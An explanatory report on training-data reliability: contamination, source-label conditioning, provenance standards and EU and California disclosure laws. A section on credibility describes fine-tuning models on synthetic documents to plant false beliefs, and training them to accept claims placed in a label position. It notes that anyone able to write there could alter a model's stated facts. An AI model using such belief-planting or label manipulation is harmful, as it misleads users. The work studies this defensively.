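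How much this overlap matters depends on what the test measures. If a test asks what share of Norvale's households had no heating, a model that learned the figure from the official report has the knowledge the test is meant to measure. But in a reading test, a model that remembers the passage can answer without reading it. Overlap distorts a reasoning test most if the source contains a worked solution.

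*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) offers a small check on this. Its researchers tested a model on physics problems adapted from public papers and teaching material, which may have been in its pretraining data, and on a private set written by people. Reinforcement learning raised the scores by 5.6 to 5.9 points on all three tests, so familiarity with the public sources doesn't seem to have inflated the gain. That familiarity could still have raised the scores before and after training by the same amount.

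*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) avoids overlap with training text by writing new questions from existing source material. Three leading models were much worse at guessing missing parts of these questions than of questions in older benchmarks, which suggests the models had not memorized the new questions.

When a builder compares originals with web copies, leaked test material could favor either side. The web copies may include more forum posts with test questions, while the originals may include more of the papers and articles the tests were based on. The builder should run the same filter on both corpora and report how many questions it matched in each, because removing leaks from only one could create a difference as large as the one being measured.

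## Attaching source labels during training

After screening, deduplication and the removal of test questions, a corpus still mixes originals with copies and reliable sites with unreliable ones. Removing every doubtful page would also remove a lot of useful text. A builder can instead keep the pages and label each one with its source, such as its web address. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that without labels, a model has to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. A scraped copy of an official report has the same style as the report, so the model can't use style to tell them apart.

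Source labels could improve a model's answers in two ways. The model might keep claims from different sources apart, so that a user could ask for the official figure and get it. Or it might learn more from sources that have proved reliable, which would improve its answers even when nobody mentions a source. Experiments with artificial data give some support to both ideas, but tests on real web text have mostly measured effects other than these.

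### The training objective

In ordinary pretraining, a program adjusts the model to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is a token in the document and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Putting a label $c$ in front of the document changes this to

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

Here the model can use the label but doesn't have to predict it. A builder who also wants the model to predict the label adds the label's own tokens to the loss:

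$$L_{\text{both}} = L_{\text{text}} - \sum_j \log p(c_j \mid c_{<j})$$

Including the source label in the training loss is of doubtful value when the label comes before the text. In a shuffled corpus, the model can only guess which website comes next, so predicting the label teaches it little except how common each site is. Gao and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training on the label slightly lowered later test scores, and they left the label out of the loss.

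Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It labels a document by putting the site's domain name and a blank line before the text. A model that always trains with labels does badly without them. When Gao and colleagues labeled every document for the whole run, the model's score on the harder ARC questions fell from 42.7 to 28.8. MeCo therefore leaves labels out of the last tenth of training, without changing the total amount of training.

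In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) instead leave the label empty for a tenth of the text throughout training, so that every intermediate version of the model also works without labels.

### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li tested labels with the same kind of invented biographies they had used to study rewriting. One-eighth of the training tokens described a group of people whose facts the model saw 100 times each. The other seven-eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model never saw most of them. This second portion of the text was junk, because the model could learn almost nothing useful from it.

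The researchers then measured how much the model had stored about the useful group. The table compares this with the amount stored after training on useful biographies alone for 100 exposures.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity lost, no label | Capacity lost, useful text labeled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not reported |

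The label was one special token at the start of each useful biography, and the model had to learn on its own what the token meant. With the label, the model still needed 300 exposures to store what it would have stored from 100 without the junk, but 1,000 exposures weren't quite enough when the label was missing.

When the junk seven-eighths described only 1,000 people, repeatedly and in different wording, the model stored as much about the useful group as it did without any junk. It presumably learned about the 1,000 people early and then had little more to store. This suggests that a thousand pages repeating one fact take up less of a model's capacity than a thousand pages of unrelated trivia, such as product serial numbers.

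Allen-Zhu and Li suggest starting every web page with its domain name, so that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because none of the junk was false or contradicted the useful biographies. The label marked text whose facts would come up again, which is different from text whose facts are true. Websites that all repeated Norvale's uncorrected 12 percent would meet that standard as easily as the statistics office.

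### Tags that predict which statements are true

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing truth. They collected facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions per person, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. A question might ask what "xyz" did, and the answer would be "queen". Separate definitions linked the aliases to the real names, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source.

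In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions, answers and definitions, using the two tags described in the first section. One tag always marked correct definitions and the other always marked wrong ones. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, all correct regardless of their tag.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing any tags. The model did slightly better on aliases that had been introduced with the reliable tag. This gap was consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The second stage contained no questions, so the model could not have learned there that the tags mattered, which means the first stage had changed how it learned from later text.

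How this happens is still unclear. One proposal is that the first stage changes the model's weights so that training on a reliably tagged definition also shifts its answers to related questions. The researchers found some support for this: the weight changes that definitions and questions would cause were more alike when the definitions had the reliable tag.

Some of the new definitions had a tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind those aliases, the model did better than it did for aliases defined with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust, in which an unfamiliar source should rank somewhere between a good one and a bad one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one.

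They also varied how often the tags were right. The model ignored tags that were right half the time. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, it absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one. If a model had learned that official statistics are nearly always right, the label might make it absorb the Norvale office's uncorrected figure more readily than a newspaper's correct one.

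The effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and also appeared in three other model families. This makes it more plausible that large models do something similar in pretraining. But the experiment measured recall of artificial definitions, and even there, the effect disappeared on the direct questions unless the person's name came last.

### Web addresses as labels

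In the best-known experiment on ordinary web pages, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on the DCLM web corpus. Training on 160 billion tokens with labels gave the same average score as training on 240 billion tokens without them, so labels cut the data needed by a third. The table shows four of the ten tests. OpenBookQA covers school science, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge.

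| Test | Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | MeCo, 160 billion tokens | Ordinary, 240 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.2 | 38.5 | 37.8 |
| MMLU | 36.1 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average of ten tests | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA account for 8.5 of the 10 points of net improvement summed across the ten tests. The MMLU score barely changed, so the labels don't seem to have given the model much more academic knowledge.

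The 3.3-point gain on TruthfulQA is encouraging, but it is too small to show that labels make a model more truthful. TruthfulQA is the only one of the ten tests built to measure truthfulness, and if labels helped a model separate rumors from reference works, its score there should rise. But the gain is only about 27 of the test's 817 questions, and Gao and colleagues trained each model once. Training on more unlabeled text gave most of the same gain.

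Further experiments suggest that the labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Replacing each address with a meaningless code preserved the benefit, so the model didn't need the sites' names. It could have learned each site's reliability from these codes, or just as easily the site's topics and style.

Gao and colleagues also put web addresses in front of test questions. On CommonsenseQA, without solved examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The address of an invented quiz site also raised the score by about 6 points. That site has no record of accuracy, so the model was probably responding to the words in the address and the kind of text they suggest, rather than to anything it had learned about which sites are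 reliable.

Later studies found similar savings in training, under narrower conditions. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but only when five solved examples came before each test question. With the examples, the labeled model's final average was 47.8 and the ordinary model's was 46.7. Without them, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7, which is no clear difference.

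Labels for topic and format did not help, and neither did quality scores rounded to whole numbers. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule but could not reproduce its benefit, possibly because they used a different corpus, model and set of tests.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that the level of detail in a label matters. With quality scores given to a tenth of a point, a model trained on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 100 billion. Web addresses had produced the same result, while detailed topic labels required 80 billion tokens. Using web addresses and detailed quality scores together brought no further gain by the end of training.

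They also placed labels after the text and did include them in the loss:

$$L_{\text{after}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \sum_j \log p(c_j \mid x, c_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the whole document. A label in this position can't help the model interpret the document, but predicting it gives the model practice in recognizing what kind of text it has just read. Some labels helped here too, though less than the best ones did in front. Detailed topic labels raised the average from 46.7 to 47.3, while web addresses reached only 46.8.

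These comparisons suggest that the savings depend little on who published a page. FineWeb-Edu's quality score, a classifier's estimate of educational value, worked almost as well as the address. A full address also contains more than provenance, since its last part often briefly summarizes the page and so makes the following words easier to predict.

Neither study by Fan's team tested factuality. Both used the same nine benchmarks, which cover school science, academic subjects, common sense and language. The first study also had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts about health and history, with correctness as one of four criteria, but it did so to compare ways of using labels during generation.

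At least one large model has used source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model from StepFun with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Labels in front of each text gave its type, language, domain and source. The model trained on both the labels and the text at first, and later on the text only.

Before fine-tuning, Step 3.5 Flash scored 31.6 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and beat a DeepSeek model three times its size. That score reflects everything StepFun did, including its own web crawler, several quality filters and a collection of fact-rich text. Measuring what the labels contributed would require training a second model without them.

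### Questions that come without a label

Users rarely say what kind of source an answer should come from, and training with labels may make a model worse at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, made by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Labels showed the choices at none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sentences had labels, and the rest had blanks in the same place.

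The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically. The columns show how many tokens each model received.

| Levels revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
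| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when prompts were only five tokens long. With longer prompts they recovered, and the models trained with partial labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels. All four models had about the same average loss on new text without labels, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the failures on short prompts.

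A standard rule of probability helps explain this. When the label is missing, a prediction combines what the model would say under each possible label:

$$p(y \mid q) = \sum_c p(c \mid q)\, p(y \mid c, q)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $c$ is a possible label. Labeled training gives the model practice at the second factor, answering when it knows the label, but less practice at the first, inferring the label from the text. Higuchi and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with detailed labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of the difference from the model trained without labels had disappeared.

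This may be why Fan's team found a benefit only with five solved examples, which make a prompt longer and more informative. An artificial grammar has no facts to get right or wrong, but the formula applies to facts as well. Suppose a model trains on the four Norvale pages with labels, and the official page has the corrected figure. Suppose also that the model answers 9 percent with probability 0.9 under the office's label and 0.1 under any other. If it treats an unlabeled question as equally likely to belong to any of the four pages, the probability of the right answer is

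$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

The model has separated the sources almost perfectly but still usually gives the wrong figure. A developer could add the office's label to every question about statistics, which would raise the probability of the correct figure to 0.9. Otherwise, the model must also learn to prefer the official source when a question doesn't name one.

### Credible names and false claims

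*Believe It or Not* found little sign of such a preference. In most of its experiments, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test the effect of credibility, they had Claude revise the documents in four ways. One version credited well-known people and institutions, another believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday words.

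The first three versions made the model believe the claims about equally. Documents in everyday language produced weaker belief on some tests, but they were also more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with the details of the false story and stated it directly. Making them look more realistic, for example by replacing blank placeholders with names, mattered much less. The explicit warnings described in the first section, which said the claims were false, weakened belief only in the most implausible claims.

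This seems to contradict Krasheninnikov's result, and the stage of training can't explain the difference because both experiments used fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does limit how much *Believe It or Not* shows about labels in pretraining. Its signs of credibility were names scattered through the text, whereas a pretraining label appears in the same place across trillions of tokens.

The number and consistency of the documents may explain part of the difference. All 40,000 documents in a set supported the same story, and belief typically appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With so many more documents than belief required, a small effect of credibility could easily go unnoticed. Krasheninnikov's model was trained on only one short definition for each new alias, so the tag could have a larger effect. A better test of credibility would use fewer documents, or documents that contradict one another.

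The most convincing explanation is that the names had never helped the model predict what was true. Krasheninnikov's tags mattered after a first stage in which they separated right definitions from wrong ones, and stopped mattering when they were right half the time. *Believe It or Not* had no such stage. Llama could have learned about famous institutions in pretraining, but false stories on the web also cite them. A health hoax may name the World Health Organization just as a news report does. (Models have trouble with reliability in prompts too, since in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) they still moved toward advice that the prompt described as 0 percent reliable.)

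A label can have a large effect when it helps the model predict the training text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents, each preceded by a label stating the document's claim. The loss did not include the label. The researchers then put new false claims in the label and asked simple questions about them. The original model answered as if the claim were its own knowledge 9 percent of the time. This rate rose to 65 percent after training on documents about 100 claims, and to 86 percent after 10,000 claims. The training data also included true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the label as a sign of falsehood.

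This result shows that a model can learn from many examples to accept whatever appears in a certain position. That creates a security problem, because anyone who can write in that position can change what the model states as fact. Developers who train with source labels should probably prevent users, and web pages the model later reads, from supplying their own labels. The result doesn't show that models can learn which publishers to trust, because the label described a document's content instead of its source.

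### Choosing labels that could predict accuracy

A web address is the easiest label to attach because most corpora already contain it, but it may be a poor guide to accuracy. Norvale's statistics office might have only a few dozen pages in a corpus, too few for a model to learn how often the office is right. A shared label such as "official statistics" would combine the track records of thousands of offices. However, *Beyond URLs* found that detailed labels improved general scores more than broad ones. A builder could use both, putting the type of source before the publisher. An identifier for each document is even more specific and can let a model cite what it trained on, but a single document has no track record from which the model could learn reliability.

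The label also has to be accurate. A web address alone would mislabel the reposts and readers' comments described earlier, and it wouldn't mark retracted papers. Separate labels for the original publisher, the type of text, the date and any correction would avoid most of these errors, but filling them in requires lineage records, which many corpora lack.

Accurate labels may still do little unless using them improves the model's predictions. A builder could arrange this by copying Krasheninnikov's first stage with real documents. The training text would include questions with carefully checked answers, along with labeled documents that sometimes disagree about those answers. A model that relied on the better sources would predict the answers more accurately. The builder would also need to include cases in which a good source was wrong and later corrected itself, as Norvale's office did. Otherwise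 the model might learn to accept anything with an official label, including the 12 percent.

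## Recording where the text came from

Accurate source labels and several of the earlier steps depend on good records. To keep the right copy of a report, remove retracted papers or withdraw rewrites of a corrected page, a builder has to know where each text came from and what happened to it afterwards. Saving this information is easy when a program first handles a page, but recovering it later is slow and sometimes impossible.

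### What to record

The record for a whole dataset should include its builder, date, purpose and sources, with the proportion of text from each source. It should also list the filters, their settings and the number of documents each one removed. AI2 published most of this for Olmo 3.

Each source, such as a website, a journal or an older dataset, needs its own record of the publisher, type of text, license, and collection method and dates. Recording whether the public can post on the site and where the publisher announces corrections would also help with accuracy. Existing classifications, such as the three tiers in MixtureVitae, often serve legal purposes instead. If the source is an older dataset, a link to its record lets the new dataset's builder check for inherited problems, such as leaked test questions.

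Each document's record should identify the exact version of the page and list every change to its text, in order. It should also include a hash of the raw file and another of the final text. RAND lists hashes and digital signatures among the ways to verify a document's integrity. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the text since the builder stored it, but not that the text was accurate.

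This invented record describes the corrected version of Norvale's heating report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Norvale heating report, version 2 |
| Publisher and type | Norvale statistics office, official report |
| First published | March 2021 |
| Correction | September 2021: households without heating changed from 12 to 9 percent |
| Replaces | Version 1, last crawled in August 2021 |
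| Crawled | February 2023, from the office's own site |
| License | Open license, stated on the page |
| Raw file | Location in the archive, and hash |
| Extraction | Trafilatura, with version number; removed menus and one chart |
| Filtering | Passed the language and quality filters |
| Deduplication | One of three similar pages on two sites; kept as the original publisher's latest version |
| Final text | 655 words, and hash |
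| Use in training | Four exposures; parent of six rewrites |
| Looked for but not found | Name of the author |

The extraction entry would help an auditor who found that a model could give the 9 percent figure but not its margin of error, because the missing chart may have contained the margin. The explicit entry in the last row matters because an empty field could mean that nobody had looked for a correction notice. Software can fill in most of the other rows, but recognizing a correction notice is harder because publishers word them in many ways.

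### Six standards

Several groups have published standards for such records. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed one in 2018, inspired by the datasheets that come with electronic components. The dataset's builder answers several dozen questions in prose about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A datasheet can document a gap in the data, such as the missing authors in FineWeb, but can't recover the missing information.

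Data Statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in the same year, focus on the people behind a text. The dataset's builder describes the variety of language, the writers or speakers, the annotators, and the situation in which people produced the text. For a web corpus, many of these details are unknown. The situation may be the most useful detail for factual accuracy, since the same sentence can be a joke on a forum and a sincere claim in a parliamentary debate.

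Google researchers introduced Data Cards in 2022 to document datasets for readers with different levels of expertise. A card starts with a short overview and adds detail further down. It also gives the builders' reasons for decisions that a reader couldn't work out from the data, such as leaving out a source.

PROV, which the web standards body W3C published in 2013, describes lineage in a form software can process. It has three basic elements: entities (things such as files and texts), activities (processes that use or produce them) and agents (the people, organizations or software responsible). For the Norvale report, the crawled page and the clean text are both entities. Extraction is the activity that used the page and generated the text, and the builder is the agent responsible for the extraction. A separate link records that the text derives from the page.

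PROV also has narrower kinds of derivation, including revision, quotation and primary source. A builder can record three links to the earlier report: the corrected report revises it, the news portal's repost quotes it, and the newspaper story uses it as a primary source. When the office corrects its figure, a program can follow these links from the old version to all known texts derived from it. But PROV doesn't specify how detailed a record must be. If a builder recorded an entire pipeline as one activity, nobody could tell from the record which step had removed the publication date.

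Croissant, released in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's license, creators, files and fields. It extends a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their content to search engines. Software can use the description to find a dataset and load it without custom code. A dataset's builder can declare a field for the original publisher or the parent document, but that field may be empty or wrong in every row.

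The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Mastercard, designed its provenance standards for businesses that buy or exchange data. The standards are a fixed list of fields grouped under source, provenance and use. The fields include who issued the dataset, any earlier dataset it drew on, where and when the data originated, the license and the intended use.

| Standard | Usual level of detail | Machine-readable | Main use |
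|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Whole dataset | No, mostly prose | Deciding whether a dataset suits a purpose |
| Data Statements | Whole dataset, especially its writers and annotators | No, mostly prose | Judging whose language it represents |
| Data Cards | Whole dataset, from overview to details | Partly | Explaining a dataset to varied readers |
| PROV | Anything from a dataset to a sentence | Yes | Following texts through each change |
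| Croissant | Dataset, files and fields | Yes | Finding and loading datasets |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Whole dataset | Yes | Checking data before buying or accepting it |

A corpus builder could reasonably combine a datasheet for human readers, a Croissant file for software and PROV links for individual documents. None of the six standards requires anyone to check whether the claims in a text are true.

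### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish some information about where their training text came from. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what they have to disclose.

| Kind of data | Required disclosure |
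|---|---|
| All training text | One of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3 percent of all the public text data used; a general description of the others |
| Sites the provider crawled | Crawler names, collection dates, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| Text licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider used any |
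| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic text | Names of the models that generated it, or a description of unreleased ones |
| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

Small companies can list the top 5 percent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. All providers have to update the summary if they train the model further on data that changes the summary's contents.

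The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that a May 2026 agreement to amend the AI Act did not delay these duties.

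The thresholds leave out a lot that matters for accuracy. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's tokens, so a provider with a similar mixture would not have to name them. The middle size range covers both a corpus of 2 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that uses its archive doesn't have to list the websites in it. The template also doesn't require providers to give the exact proportions of their sources, or to explain how they removed duplicates or chose which copy to keep.

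These omissions are partly deliberate, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets and intended the summaries to serve copyright enforcement, data protection, diversity, research and fair competition. Factual accuracy isn't among its listed aims, although the Commission expects the summaries to help researchers evaluate a model's limitations.

### Checking a source from a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade public summaries of training content using 242 metrics. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether readers can find, understand and act on it. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026.

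The number has grown quickly since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the same project at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries at the start of December 2026, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab found none. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
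|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus, has the highest grades. The grades apply to the documents, not the models, and outsiders can't check a closed developer's summary against the corpus.

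The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) describes the most common gaps in the summaries. Most providers named Common Crawl without identifying the version, although each version contains different pages. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled. Some, such as Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so a site owner could not tell which ones to block. Others used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. According to the lab's tracker, the AI Office is now investigating whether the summaries comply.

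Suppose a resident of Norvale wants to know whether a model was trained on the town's heating report. The statistics office's website has only a few dozen pages, so even a complete summary may omit it because it falls outside the top 10 percent of domains. If the summary named a Common Crawl version, the resident could search that version for the office's address. But a match would show only that the page had been available. AI2, for example, discarded about 96 percent of its crawled documents through filtering and deduplication. The resident would still not know whether the model was trained on the page or, if it was, whether that copy gave the figure as 12 or 9 percent.

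The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they crawled a domain not on the list. This disclosure is voluntary, and it would not identify which version of a page the provider crawled either. Outsiders can look up the text itself only if the developer releases its corpus, as AI2 does.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures since 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of a generative AI system (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The law covers systems, including free ones, that are available to Californians and were released since the start of 2022.

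Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that California law requires developers to cover when they disclose their training data. Developers have to describe the datasets' sources or owners, their purpose, the number of data points and the kinds of data. They also have to disclose any copyrighted material, purchases or licenses, personal information and aggregate consumer information. The other topics are cleaning and processing, the collection period, the dates of first use and synthetic data. The law exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation or federal defense. It sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

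AB 2013 has no equivalent of the EU's 3 percent and 10 percent thresholds, so developers decide how much detail is enough. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A reader could not tell from these categories whether the data includes a particular newspaper, let alone an article that the newspaper later corrected.

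xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of these claims, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). CAIDP, an AI policy group, supports the law. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the appeal concerns only the injunction, so a ruling may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

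### How good existing records are

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets on popular hosting sites, mainly datasets for fine-tuning. Zewe, in *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, reports that more than 70 percent lacked some license information and about half had information with errors. By tracing the datasets to their origins, the researchers cut the share with unspecified licenses to about 30 percent. The correct licenses were often more restrictive than the ones listed on the hosting sites.

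More than half of the missing licenses were therefore recoverable, but only through extra research. Licenses are among the easier facts to recover, since a dataset usually has only a few and somebody may have published them. There may be no surviving record of who wrote a reposted web page or the date of a deleted correction. The audit's error rate applies only to the datasets' records, because the audit didn't test whether their contents were true.

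Model documentation has similar gaps. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of the hosting site Hugging Face in which only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard page describing a model. Those cards often departed from the recommended structure and contents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern training data: 12 on how the developer acquired it, three on processing, and five on properties such as size and languages. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the least transparent topics, along with computing power and the use and impact of the finished models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't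 rule out that test questions in the training data raised the models' test scores.

The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition made several indicators stricter and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information. Even if a company scored well, an outsider could not check most of its sources. For example, a company can earn the point for public datasets by naming its five largest.

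### Whether documentation makes models better

There seems to be no direct evidence that documentation makes a model more accurate or more honest. Zewe writes that better information about datasets could improve accuracy, but reports no experiment that measured this. Hohensinner and colleagues suggest using provenance to trace misinformation back to flawed sources, a plausible idea that they don't report testing.

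It would be surprising if records affected a model directly, because ordinary pretraining uses only the text. Two developers who trained on the same text in the same way would get the same model, even if only one had a datasheet. Records can change a model only if somebody uses them to choose, correct or label the text. Comparing companies doesn't help much in measuring the effect of records. IBM leads the transparency index, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to a group that averages 36, but these companies also differ in budget, training methods and customers.

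Records can improve reliability indirectly by making it possible to correct training text, withdraw it and trace where it went. Li and colleagues used them to trace leaked test questions through chains of datasets. A builder can also use them to get from a retraction notice to copies of the paper, or from Norvale's correction to the rewrites of the old report.

This case depends on somebody finding the errors first. Suppose people have identified 10 percent of the false claims in a corpus, and the builder can use its records to find 80 percent of the copies of each. If every false claim has the same number of copies, the builder can fix 8 percent of the false text. Perfect records would raise this to only 10 percent. Records should therefore help most in fields where institutions already publish corrections, such as official statistics, law and medicine.

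Correcting the text may also change the model less than expected. In the fine-tuning study with Wikipedia text, the more accurate documents did not produce the more accurate model.

Provenance records have even less connection to honesty. A record could show that another model wrote a set of fine-tuning answers. If a developer learned that this model tended to understate its uncertainty, they could remove those answers, which might make the new model more honest. But information about who wrote the pretraining text would not teach a model to indicate when it lacks an answer.

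An experiment on documentation would have to compare builders as well as models. Researchers could give two groups of builders the same corpus and the same list of 1,000 corrections, but give only one group the lineage records. They could then measure how many affected documents each group found, how long it took and how much correct text it removed. Training a model on each group's corrected corpus would show whether differences in the corrections affected the models' answers.

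### Cost, secrecy and lawsuits

One objection to detailed records is their cost. Storage is a small part of it, since a 500-byte record for each of the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication would take about 4.9 terabytes. Human work is much more expensive. Spending one minute on each of a million websites would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A builder can reduce this cost by saving the automatic fields for every page and having people check only the most important sources. Starting early also helps, because information can be hard to recover later. The Commission accepts that some information about older models may be too hard to recover, and lets their providers leave gaps if they explain them.

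Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. The concern is reasonable for detailed lists, since choosing sources takes skill and money. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret the law would expose. The judge who refused the injunction similarly faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

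The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs this information because a few large companies otherwise control what people know about the systems they use. But at the November hearing, one appeals judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Neither law comes close to requiring the document-level records that would help most with accuracy. A developer can keep those records private, so trade secrecy is an argument against publishing them, not against keeping them. An outside auditor could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

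Fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because even a private record can become evidence in court. A developer that has trained on pirated books may prefer not to have a list of them. But missing records don't remove the liability, and they can make a company less believable. Meta, sued in a copyright case, identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. The judge said the likelihood that these were all of them "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

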